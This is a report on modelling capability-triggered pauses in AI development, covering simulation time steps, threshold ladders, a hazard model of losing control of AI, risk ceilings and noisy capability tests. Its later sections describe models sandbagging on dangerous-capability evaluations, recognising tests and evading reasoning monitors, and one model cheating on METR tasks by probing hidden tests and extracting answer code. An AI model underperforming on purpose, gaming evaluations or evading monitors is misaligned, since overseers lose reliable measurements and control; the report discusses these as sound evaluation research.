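The AI Futures Project describes two other ways progress could continue during a pause that sends all computing power to customers. People would still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and companies might stockpile data for later training. A modeller could represent these gains by leaving m slightly above 0, so that capability rises slowly during the pause, or by storing them separately and adding them when training restarts. The second method seems to suit data better, because data can't improve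 a model until someone trains on it.

Safeguard work may not continue at its normal pace either. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same takeoff model as Gan's paper, lets safety research continue while capability research stops. Gan also considers a pause in which customers get all the computing power. Safety learning then continues at half its normal rate, because Gan assumes that half of it needs no dedicated compute; the company might learn it by studying models already in use. If safeguard work in the worked example also fell to half speed, the missing 6.8 units would take 13.6 months, doubling the length of the pause.

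The AI Futures Project would prefer to include some safety compute in its pause. It worries that regulators couldn't easily tell safety research from capability research. If they mistook capability research for safety research, the simulated company would be adding to C through work labelled as S.

### When the time step is too long

The worked example has an exact solution, but most takeoff simulations don't, so a computer moves them forward in steps. The program notices a crossing only at the end of a step, by which time capability may be well past the threshold. This is overshoot. Running the pseudo-code with different steps shows how bad it can get:

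| Length of step | C when the pause begins | Months of pause | C reaches 10 at month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 4.00 | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| 1 month | 4.31 | 7 | 32.3 |
| 3 months | 4.70 | 9 | 34.3 |
| 6 months | 5.98 | 12 | 37.3 |
| 12 months | 9.16 | 12 | 37.3 |

These figures use exact growth within each step, so all of the error comes from the switch. With yearly steps, C is 3.57 at the first check and 9.16 at the second. The company stops for a year, but by then its model can do tasks about 36 times as long as the threshold allows. Someone who looked only at the final date would conclude the rule was stricter than it is.

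The pauses in the table are too long partly because of the order of the lines. Line 3 uses the value of S from the end of the previous step, so the pause continues after the safeguards are finished. Moving line 4 above line 3 fixes this, but in the yearly version the safeguards then reach 24 units at month 24, above the required 20, and the simulation never pauses. With yearly steps, the same rule and parameters can therefore give a twelve-month pause or none, depending on the order of these two lines, while with short steps the order hardly matters.

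*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, which has a default time step of one year. Epoch AI found that different steps gave similar answers as long as they were short enough. A year is a sensible step for following investment over the model's usual 80-year horizon, but it's far too long for a switch that ought to turn off in month 13 and on again in month 20.

GATE would need other changes too. It searches for the path of investment that gives people the most consumption over time, starting from a guess and improving it by small adjustments. An on/off switch makes this search harder because most small adjustments don't affect the switch, but a few flip it. To avoid this, a modeller could replace the sudden drop in m with a steep but smooth slope around the threshold. In the standard version, GATE's imaginary planner also knows the future, so it could cut investment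 before the pause, which a company taken by surprise couldn't do.

In a simpler simulation, the crossing date is easy to find. In the worked example, C is 3.93 at month 13 and 4.31 at month 14. A straight line between these points reaches 4 at month 13.184, about two hours from the exact answer of 13.187. Where growth is more erratic, the program can go back to the start of the step and halve it repeatedly until it has located the crossing. Many standard equation solvers do this automatically and call it event detection. The program then runs up to the crossing, sets m to 0 and completes the rest of the step with the switch off. It has to handle the end of the pause the same way, by finding the date when S reaches 20.

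Some overshoot is realistic, though, because a developer trains a model for weeks or months and may discover only afterwards that it is past the threshold. The AI Futures Project wants companies to have contingency plans for a training run that "ends up more capable than expected". To include such overshoot, a modeller should add training runs and test dates to the simulation explicitly and keep the time step short. Otherwise the size of the overshoot depends on the time step, which somebody probably chose to save computing time.

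### Ladders of thresholds

Most developers' policies contain several thresholds with increasingly strict consequences. A table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarizes one policy's thresholds as "High (do not release)" and "Critical (stop development)". For each threshold, a simulation needs to specify the value of C at which it applies, the safeguards it requires and the activity it stops. In this example, High would turn off the deployment switch and Critical would turn off m.

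A rung can also require something other than safeguards. Stelling and colleagues quote the policy of Magic, an AI coding company, which sets thresholds on general benchmarks and starts testing for dangerous capabilities when its models pass them. If those tests don't exist yet, the company promises to halt development "until our dangerous capability evaluations are ready". In a simulation, this would be a low rung with its own stock of finished tests.

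Suppose the worked example has a second threshold at C = 7, which requires a safeguard stock of 30. Line 3 must now find the highest requirement among the thresholds that C has reached, and turn the switch off if S is below it. The run pauses at C = 4 until month 20, as before. It reaches C = 7 at month 26.9 with a stock of 26.9, pauses for another 3.1 months, and reaches C = 10 at month 35.1.

Without the rung at C = 4, the run would still reach C = 10 at month 35.1. It would reach C = 7 earlier, at month 20.1, and wait there for 9.9 months until the stock reached 30. The lower rung only moves 6.8 months of waiting from C = 7 to C = 4. If the upper rung required only 25 units, the pause at C = 4 would leave enough time to finish them, and the run would pass C = 7 without stopping. Adding up the pauses that each rung would cause by itself therefore overstates the delay.

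This arithmetic relies on a single stock for both rungs. The weapons tripwire in Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment requires both reliable refusals and secure weights, and progress on refusals does little to secure the weights. A simulation should give them separate stocks and keep the switch off until both are sufficient, so the slower one determines how long the pause lasts.

The capability level at which a pause happens may matter more than its length. Gan assumes that a more capable model poses more risk per month of use, which favours pausing at the lower threshold. The AI Futures Project would rather save most of the pause time for late in takeoff, when going too fast is riskier and more capable AI can help with safety work. Gan tested this by moving a single twelve-month pause within an 18-month takeoff. The best time to start was the beginning, even if safety research became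 three times as productive by the end. It shifted to month 9.2 only if half of the early safety knowledge also stopped being useful for later models. Nobody has measured how much of that knowledge carries over, so a modeller should test thresholds at several capability levels.

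## How do results differ from those of a delay fixed in advance?

In the worked example, subtracting 6.8 months of progress would have given the same final date as the threshold pause, but only because the example had a single run. Forecasters run a simulation many times with different parameter values. A triggered pause delays some of these runs far more than others, whereas a fixed delay sets them all back equally.

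### Two takeoff speeds

Suppose capability could also grow 1.5 times as fast, at 0.375e^(0.1C) doublings a month, while safeguard work still adds 1 unit a month. This fast run reaches the threshold at month 8.8 instead of month 13.2. The safeguard stock is then 8.8, so development pauses for 11.2 months until the stock reaches 20.

| Month when C reaches 10 | Original run | Fast run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
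| No pause | 25.3 | 16.9 | 8.4 |
| Fixed delay of 6.8 months | 32.1 | 23.7 | 8.4 |
| Threshold pause | 32.1 | 28.1 | 4.0 |

The trigger delays the fast run by 4.4 months more than the original run, because less protective work is finished when capability reaches the threshold. Both runs leave C = 4 at month 20, so the fast run no longer has a lead at that point. The remaining gap of 4.0 months arises as C rises from 4 to 10.

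A slow run may not pause. At half the original speed, capability reaches the threshold at month 26.4, more than six months after the safeguards are finished, and C = 10 arrives at month 50.6. A fixed delay would postpone C = 10 to month 57.4 even though the safeguards were already finished.

In a forecast made of many runs, a fixed delay therefore shifts the whole range of dates, whereas the trigger shifts mainly the early end. No single fixed delay can reproduce this effect. If the half-speed, original and fast runs have equal weight, the average pause is 6.0 months. Adding 6.0 months to every run would give the right average date, but it would put the earliest arrival of C = 10 at month 22.9 instead of month 28.1.

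The range narrows only because safeguard work goes at the same pace in both runs. Whatever speeds up capability research, such as better AI assistants, might speed up safeguard work by the same factor. The fast run's stock would then reach 20 at month 13.3, and the run would reach C = 10 at month 21.4. The gap between the runs would be 10.7 months, wider than with no pause.

Safeguard work could also be harder than expected. If it added only half a unit a month, the original run would stay paused until month 40 and reach C = 10 at month 52.1. A fixed delay hides this uncertainty because it ends on schedule whether or not the safeguards work. With a trigger, forecasting capability also requires forecasting safety research.

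### Four ways to pace development

The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States has four options. Three appear earlier in this report: a pause, which the group sees as a stopgap; the compute minimums of 70% for customers and 25% for safety research; and the nine-month rule on models used for research. The fourth is a risk limit. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's work, and the government would cap that risk at, say, 1% a month.

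The compute minimums are fixed in advance, although the group wants the government to measure capabilities and adjust the percentages. The nine-month rule is also fixed, but its effect depends on the speed of takeoff. When the original run of the worked example reaches C = 4, a nine-month-old model is at C = 1.1, and using it for research would cut the rate of progress by about 25%. In the fast run, a model that old would date from just before the run began, and the cut would be about 33%. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, since people who doubt that takeoff will be fast should expect the rule to have little effect.

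The risk limit is the group's ideal, and it takes the most information into account. A company could meet it by slowing down, or by withdrawing a misbehaving model, paying for more monitoring or choosing a less efficient design that is easier to control. The assessors would have the same access as employees and would forecast the risk for a stated period ahead. They can't wait for results, because after an irreversible failure nobody could correct the rule.

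### Gan's model of capability, safety and hazard

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* simulates versions of all four options, so it allows a direct comparison between fixed and state-dependent rules. Three equations do most of the work. The first, from which the worked example borrowed its partial pauses, gives the pace of capability:

pace = φ(F) × √(xK)

As before, F is capability, which runs from 0 at Automated Coder to 1 at the end of takeoff. K is computing power, and x is the share of it that goes to capability research. At full speed, x is 50%, safety research gets 5% and customers get the rest. The productivity of research, φ(F), rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1. K grows eightfold over the same period, which multiplies the pace of research by √8, so by the end research is 28 times as fast as at the start. F therefore takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and only 3 more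 to reach 1.

The second equation gives the monthly growth of safety knowledge, S, which takes the place of the safeguard stock:

growth of S = 0.086a × (0.5 + 0.5√(s/0.05))

Here s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research, and a is the productivity of that research relative to Gan's fitted value. With a = 1 and the usual 5% share, S grows by 0.086 per month. Because of the square root, putting all the computing power into safety research makes S grow only 2.74 times as fast.

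The third equation turns capability and knowledge into a hazard, the monthly rate at which humans irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is state hazard, the danger from having a model of capability F in use for a month. The term k(F) × pace is step hazard, the danger from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge scales both down. At the usual share, each month of research reduces all later hazard by 8.3%.

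In the worked example, the only downside of waiting at the threshold was lost time. In this model, a pause removes only the step hazard, and the paused company still runs an AI system that could escape control. Slowing down without learning anything can therefore increase the total danger. If safety research achieves nothing, Gan's version of the compute minimums raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule restricting research to older models raises it by 16.8 points.

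If H is the hazard summed over all the months, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability therefore corresponds to H = 1.386.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan took the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The risk limit lowers that chance to about 40%. The United States can delay for about a year before a rival catches up. These figures are judgments that the group offered as examples, and it stressed its uncertainty about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of making AI safe.

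The value 0.086 comes from the drop to 40%. Gan assumed that the risk limit would help as much as a twelve-month pause at the start, with computing power held constant. The knowledge gained in twelve months multiplies later hazard by 0.356, which reduces the total from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018 to the hazard, and the new total of 0.511 gives a 40% probability. Nobody has measured how a month of safety research changes the chance of catastrophe, so 0.086 is somebody's opinion expressed in different units.

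The 75% is high compared with other estimates. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. But the minimum productivity needed to meet the limit on hazard and the deadline stayed the same when Gan repeated the analysis with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% and tightened the limit in proportion.

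### How a risk ceiling sets the pace

A risk ceiling caps the hazard and slows development as far as needed to stay under the cap. To find the permitted pace, set the hazard equal to the ceiling, c, and solve the third equation:

pace = [c × e^S − h(F)] / k(F)

The company moves at this pace or at full speed, whichever is slower. If the calculated pace is negative, the current model is too dangerous even without further progress, and a halt will bring the company back under the ceiling only once S has grown. Gan moves the computing power freed by the slowdown into safety research.

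The main scenario sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. At full speed, hazard passes this level at month 13.1, so the ceiling has no effect until then.

The formula behaves more like a switch than it appears to. For a model close to F = 1, h is 2.82 and k is about 8.1. The permitted pace is zero when S = 4.05 and reaches the unregulated company's pace at the same point when S = 4.74. Knowledge has to grow only enough to halve the hazard once for the permitted pace to rise that far. Gan assumes that state and step hazard are equal at full speed, so this is true at every level of capability.

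Every quantity in the formula has to be known exactly at every moment. Gan acknowledges that the paper idealizes the measurement of hazard. The proposal would use a weighted average of estimates from assessors who may disagree. The AI Futures Project also notes that METR's existing assessment of risk at AI companies contains no quantitative estimates, so the quantitative assessment this rule needs doesn't exist yet.

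### When safety research disappoints

The pace equation contains neither safety knowledge nor its productivity. So if a rule sets the shares of computing power in advance, capability arrives on the same dates however well safety research goes, and only the risk changes. A ceiling limits the hazard, and the dates change instead.

Gan compared evaluation-triggered pauses with fixed delays by setting each rule to cause twelve months of delay at the fitted productivity of safety research, then lowering that productivity. The compute minimums in this test leave 7.7% of computing power for capability research and give 25% to safety. The risk at full speed is 75% in every row of the table.

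| Productivity of safety research | Delay with compute minimums | Risk with compute minimums | Delay with ceiling | Risk with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 12 months | 16% | 12 months | 65% |
| Half | 12 months | 40% | 25 months | 82% |
| A quarter | 12 months | 60% | 52 months | 95% |

The delay column for the ceiling shows that simulating it as a fixed twelve-month delay would be accurate in the first row, because Gan chose the ceiling to produce that delay there, but wrong by more than three years in the last row.

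The risk columns show that a rule can respond to danger and still do badly. When research is weak, the company has to move very slowly, and it spends years with a hazard just under the ceiling. The total risk ends up higher than if it had never slowed down.

Part of the difference comes from when each rule adds safety research, rather than from whether the rule is fixed. The compute minimums give safety research five times its usual share from the first day, taken from capability research, while the ceiling, as simulated, adds none until month 13.1. Extra safety research helps even without a slowdown. In Gan's scenario, a separate rule that moves computing power from customers to safety research lowers risk by 29 points without any delay.

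To keep the full-speed risk at 75% in every row, Gan made the models less dangerous whenever safety research was less productive. If the models stay equally dangerous, halving productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5%. The ceiling then lowers it to 88.1%, but this takes 32.8 months of delay. The sign of the effect on risk depends on this choice, but the delay is long either way.

### The least time a ceiling requires

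A government that promises a ceiling may also promise that no level of capability will arrive more than twelve months late. Gan shows that when safety research is weak, it can be impossible to keep both promises, however the company divides its computing power.

Consider the final model. Before any protection, its state hazard is 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The company can stay under the ceiling only if e^S is at least 57, which means that S must be at least ln 57, or 4.05. With all its computing power in safety research and the fitted productivity, the company adds 0.086 × 2.74 = 0.236 to S each month. It therefore needs at least 4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months. In general, takeoff must last at least

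ln(h(1)/c) / (0.236a) months.

The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. The final model needs at least 17.2/a months of learning, where a is the productivity of safety research as a fraction of its fitted value. This minimum reaches 30 months at a = 17.2/30 = 0.57, so if safety research has less than 57% of its fitted productivity, no rule can stay under this ceiling and meet this deadline. At half the fitted productivity, the final model would need 34.4 months of learning, and pausing earlier or later wouldn't help.

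The calculation favours the company because it allocates all computing power to safety for the whole period, which would leave none to build the final model, and because it ignores step hazard. A policy that Gan constructed, in which the company learns for a year and then develops, needs a productivity of 0.69. It is unknown whether any policy works at productivities between 0.57 and 0.69.

The worked example has a simpler version of the same limit. If nobody would tolerate a pause longer than twelve months, the original run must resume by month 25.2, so safeguard work must average at least 20/25.2 = 0.79 units a month. The fast run must resume by month 20.8, which requires at least 0.96 units a month. A modeller can calculate this minimum before simulating anything. If plausible rates of safeguard work fall below it, the simulated developer must break either its safety condition or its time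 limit, and the rule should specify which.

Gan recomputed the main results for a 36-month takeoff, refitting the other numbers to the same judgments. The bound fell only from 0.57 to 0.50, and the ceiling used 26 months of delay at half productivity instead of 25. But the ceiling no longer raised the risk at half productivity, leaving it almost unchanged.

### A low monthly limit can allow a high total

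A hazard of 0.0492 per month for 30 months adds up to 1.476, or a 77% chance of catastrophe. This is worse than the 75% that the ceiling was meant to improve on. The actual risk is lower whenever the company spends time well below the ceiling. Under the same ceiling, Gan's policy of learning first has a risk of only 2% at the fitted productivity. If the company instead slows down only when it has to, the risk is 65%, much closer to the 77% maximum.

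The AI Futures Project's figure of 1% a month has the same weakness. At that rate, three companies together reach a 40% chance of catastrophe in about 17 months. If the limit stretches takeoff to 30 months and each company stays at 1% a month, the chance rises to 59%. The group did suggest that early months would carry less risk than later ones, so it treated 1% as an average and expected the monthly maximum to be higher.

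A simulation can avoid the problem by capping total hazard instead. Holding the chance of catastrophe to 40% would require keeping total hazard below 0.511, and each month of waiting would add to the total. Gan mentions such a cap and points out that the same arithmetic about deadlines applies to it.

### Whether to slow down early or late

If a country can delay for only a year, the timing of the pause may matter as much as its length. The AI Futures Project would use most of the delay late in takeoff, and objects that compute minimums use it up while models are still fairly weak.

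Gan's baseline favours pausing at once. Suppose the company pauses for a month and afterwards carries on as it would have done. The hazard saved is roughly

mA − w,

where m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still to come and w is the hazard of running the current model while waiting. At the start, A is the full 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so with m = 0.086 the month saves 0.117. As takeoff proceeds, A shrinks because the dangerous steps are already past, and w grows because the model standing by is more dangerous. At the usual share of safety research, a pause after month 15.9 does more harm than good.

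This leaves out the AI Futures Project's main point, that later safety research is better. The table gives the full results of Gan's test of this claim. In the test, the productivity of safety research can triple during takeoff, and half the knowledge can go out of date, as might happen if methods for aligning one model work poorly on its successors. In each case the company pauses for twelve months and moves its capability compute to safety research.

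| Productivity at the end | Knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Even when the two changes together justify a long wait, waiting lowers the risk by only 3 points. Month 9.2 is halfway through the calendar, but F is then only about 0.18 by Gan's capability equation, and safety research is about 22% more productive than at the start, so month 9.2 isn't late in the AI Futures Project's sense.

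A very late pause does so badly here because the company has already run so much risk before it starts. Gan assumes that a quarter of the total hazard comes before F reaches one half, at month 15.1. Even if AI were so good at safety research by then that a pause removed all later risk, the company would already have run a 29% risk of catastrophe. That is about twice its total risk if it pauses at the start and all its knowledge stays useful.

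But the one-quarter figure is another assumption. If only 5% of the hazard came before month 15.1, the risk already taken would be about 7%, and a late pause could be the better choice. The dispute therefore depends heavily on the capability levels at which risk is concentrated, and there is even less evidence about that than about the productivity of safety research. The AI Futures Project itself says the case for starting early depends on those levels.

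Some of Gan's other results are more favourable to the late view. Across ten versions of the safety technology, with each rule reset to use a year of delay, the ceiling beat the compute minimums in two: one where the productivity of safety research tripled as capability rose, and one where it improved with the total amount of computing power. The ceiling did much worse in most of the rest, and in four of the ten it left more risk than full speed. A slower takeoff also favours a later delay. When takeoff lasts 36 months and half the knowledge fades, the best time to start the delay moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3, even with constant productivity.

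The calibration also biases the comparison. The original 40% was the AI Futures Project's estimate for a risk limit, the option it prefers because it would slow development late, but Gan treated it as the result of an early pause. In the fitted model, the ceiling, the closest rule to the group's proposal, leaves a 65% risk instead of 40%. If Gan had chosen the productivity of safety research so that the ceiling produced the 40%, that productivity would have exceeded 0.086 a month, and both rules would have looked better.

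A ceiling on hazard can force a pause to start later than would be best for total risk. With tripling productivity, fading knowledge and a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, hazard stays below the ceiling throughout only if the pause begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. If the pause begins earlier, the knowledge it produces has faded too much by the time the final models arrive. After month 15.8, the company has already exceeded the ceiling. The best permitted start, month 13.5, gives a total risk of 32%, compared with 27% for a start at month 9.2.

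*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models safety research without a pause. The computing power comes from customers, so capability still arrives on its original dates. In the main scenario, using more of that compute early lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, but customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff. Knowledge gained early again protects against more of the danger ahead than knowledge gained later. This result relies on the same scenario and judgments, so it isn't independent support for acting early.

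Both models leave out some practical reasons to start early. The AI Futures Project lists several, although it prefers a later start. A government that plans to wait for Automated Coder might change its mind, or might still be arguing about whether the milestone had been reached when AI passed a more dangerous one. Pausing early also gives regulators practice and keeps models weaker while companies are still easy to steal from, which limits what a thief can get. A modeller could represent the risk that a government changes its mind by giving a late pause some chance of never happening.

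### Adaptive speed limits

Both sides of this dispute assume that the modeller knows how danger and safety research change with capability. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask what a regulator should do without that knowledge. In their model, a company expands a technology that may turn out to be good or bad. People learn which it is partly by expanding the technology and partly by waiting at a given scale. The company may know more than the regulator, but it is too willing to take risks because it cares less about harm to others or gains more from success.

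Their answer is an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator caps how far the technology may grow, based on what it has learned by then. The company pays no tax and receives no subsidy as long as it stays below the cap. The regulator finds the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in control.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy in their model has a better worst case, whatever the company knows and however much more risk it wants to take. Part of their argument is that if the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than its own plan. If the company knows more and likes risk, it will go slower than the cap only for a strong reason, such as the chance that bad news is coming. Society bears more of the harm, so it gains at least as much from this caution as the company does.

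The worked example's threshold pause has roughly this form, with a cap that stays at C = 4 until the safeguards are ready. A fixed delay is a cap that depends only on the date. It can match the adaptive limit only if nothing the regulator learns along the way would change its plan. The result also covers pauses meant to allow time for protective work. Koh and Sanguanmoo represent this by letting a bad technology turn good at a rate that is lower when the technology is already at a large scale.

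A second theorem shows that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. This property is useful when simulating a rule meant to last for years, given that Anthropic dropped its original pause pledge less than three years after making it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's proofs require that the technology can never shrink. This fits knowledge of how to build a model better than it fits use of the model, since OpenAI withdrew its long-horizon model from its own staff. Their analysis also leaves out any effect of AI on the speed of research. They leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it, so a modeller can use the form of their rule but still has to find the limit elsewhere.

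## What happens when the evaluation is wrong or late?

Every trigger in the worked example has so far fired on time, because the simulation compared the threshold with the model's actual capability. A real developer sees only test scores, and only on certain dates. A score that is too high starts the pause early, and one that is too low lets development continue past the threshold. Even an accurate score usually arrives some time after the model crosses the threshold.

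### Three parts of a test score

To represent imperfect tests, a simulation can split each score into three parts:

M = C + b + e

M is the measured score, C is true capability, b is the bias (how far the tests are off on average), and e is the random error in a particular measurement. In the worked example, all four are in doublings of task length.

The trigger rule now compares M with a trigger level, T. If e follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a test fires the trigger with probability

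Φ((C + b − T) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With no bias and capability exactly at the trigger level, the chance is one half.

A false positive occurs when the trigger fires while C is below the threshold, and a false negative occurs when a test fails to fire the trigger while C is above it. A run can have several false negatives before it pauses. The detection lag is the time from when C actually crosses the threshold to the start of the pause. It includes the wait for the next test, the time needed to run and analyse that test, and the added delay from any false negatives.

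All this assumes that true capability is a number with a meaningful unit. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores may only rank models, without showing how much better one is than another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested part of this using METR's results for 26 AI models and 228 tasks. He estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared that with how long it took humans. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose by about the same amount each time task length doubled. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Current models are well past the flat range, so a doubling of task length is a tolerable unit for them, at least in software.

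### How large the random error is

METR measures the same quantity as the worked example's index. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled humans on each task, runs the AI model on each task six times, and fits a curve for the chance of success at each task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval for each horizon. In a normal distribution, such an interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so its width in doublings divided by 3.92 gives σ. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, a factor of 3.9 or 1.9 doublings, so σ is about 0.5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the intervals in METR's data file as of October 2026, and the last column gives the σ calculated from each.

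| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | σ in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 hours | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 0.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours | 0.7 |

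The worked example will use 0.5, which is optimistic for the two strongest models in the table. As Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and harder ones that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few were left that could show the limit of its ability. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took humans 16 hours or more.

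This also makes the intervals asymmetric. The interval for Opus 4.6 extends 2.3 doublings above the estimate but only 1.2 below it. A normal distribution is symmetric, so it understates the chance that a model is far more capable than estimated.

More long tasks would help, but they're expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 specialist hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR has extended its suite anyway. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting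 harder to measure. A modeller should recalculate σ whenever the suite changes.

### Why tests can understate capability

An AI model's score depends on the tools and instructions that the tester gives it. Elicitation means getting the model to show its full ability. METR chooses the software around the model and fixes spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. Afterwards, it checks whether the model had enough tokens (units of text) to finish. If testers have too little time for this, the score understates the model's ability, so b is negative. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) mentions that METR expected its results for OpenAI's o1 model to be underestimates for this reason.

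A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it recognises a test and has learned that a high score leads to restrictions, it has a reason to fail. Bova and colleagues cite experiments in which Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that models strategically underperformed on dangerous-capability evaluations.

The evidence that this distorts real evaluations is weaker. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) judged GPT-5 unlikely to be underperforming strategically, partly because another AI had reviewed its written reasoning. That check depends on the reasoning revealing what the model is doing. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the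 model was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Its scores on one set of biology tests fell slightly, and thezvi worries that this was sandbagging, though mostly from a general suspicion. A small drop could have many other causes.

GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and in its 2026 report on the model, METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught the misbehavior. METR may become more worried if later models misbehave much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

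In a simulation, the bias b may therefore change as capability grows. A fixed bias shifts every score by the same amount, but a model that starts sandbagging near the threshold could keep its scores just below the trigger level indefinitely.

### Why tests can overstate it

Models can also raise their scores by cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

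In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- Counting cheating attempts as failures, its usual method, gave 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours.
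- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

A trigger at 40 hours would have fired under the second and third methods but not the first. The lowest and highest readings are more than 4.5 doublings apart, about nine times the random error in the worked example. This gap comes from a choice about scoring, so a modeller shouldn't represent it with a larger σ. It would be better to run the simulation separately for each scoring rule, with a different b each time. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

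Scores may also overstate what a model can do at work, even when the model takes the test honestly. METR's standard tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a researcher often has to decide what is worth doing. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too unrealistic, and the human sample too small and biased, to tell us much about automation. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

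OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some idea of the size of the gap. By October 2026, the company estimated that its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of at most about four hours, at least two doublings below METR's figure for the older Claude Mythos Preview. Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts from METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Part of the gap may come from how OpenAI and METR count human hours. METR times people who are new to a task, and they are slower than employees who know the project.

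Whether any of this counts as bias depends on the threshold. If a developer promises to pause when a model reaches a 16-hour horizon on METR's suite, the realism of the tasks doesn't matter. If it promises to pause when AI can replace its researchers, the same score could be two doublings too high. A modeller has reason to try both positive and negative values of b, since there is little evidence for choosing one.

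### Noisy tests in the worked example

Suppose the developer in the worked example tests its model every two months and gets the results at once. The test errors are independent and unbiased, with σ = 0.5. The threshold and the trigger level are both C = 4. As before, the pause lasts until the safeguard stock reaches 20 at month 20, and for now the developer can measure that stock perfectly.

In the earlier loop, line 3 turned progress back on whenever capability was below the threshold. With noisy tests, a single score that was low by chance could end the pause. The one change the program needs is to record that a pause has begun and check only the safeguards until it ends.

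| Month of test | True C | Chance that this test fires | Share of runs that pause here | C reaches 10 at month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.88 | 1% | 1% | 35.3 |
| 12 | 3.57 | 19% | 19% | 33.3 |
| 14 | 4.31 | 73% | 58% | 31.3 |
| 16 | 5.11 | 99% | 21% | 29.3 |
| 18 | 5.98 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% | 27.3 |

The true crossing is at month 13.2, so 20% of runs pause early. Another 58% pause at month 14, as all runs would with perfect tests on this schedule, and 21% pause at month 16. The average pause is 6.0 months, the same as with perfect tests, because the early and late starts happen to balance. The error therefore hardly affects the average date here, but it spreads the runs over several months.

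The last column can mislead because the runs that miss the crossing reach C = 10 soonest, so someone who judged the rule only by its delay would prefer the worse tests. In a run that pauses at month 16, the model can already do tasks more than twice as long as the threshold allows, and it stays at that level for four months while the safeguards are unfinished.

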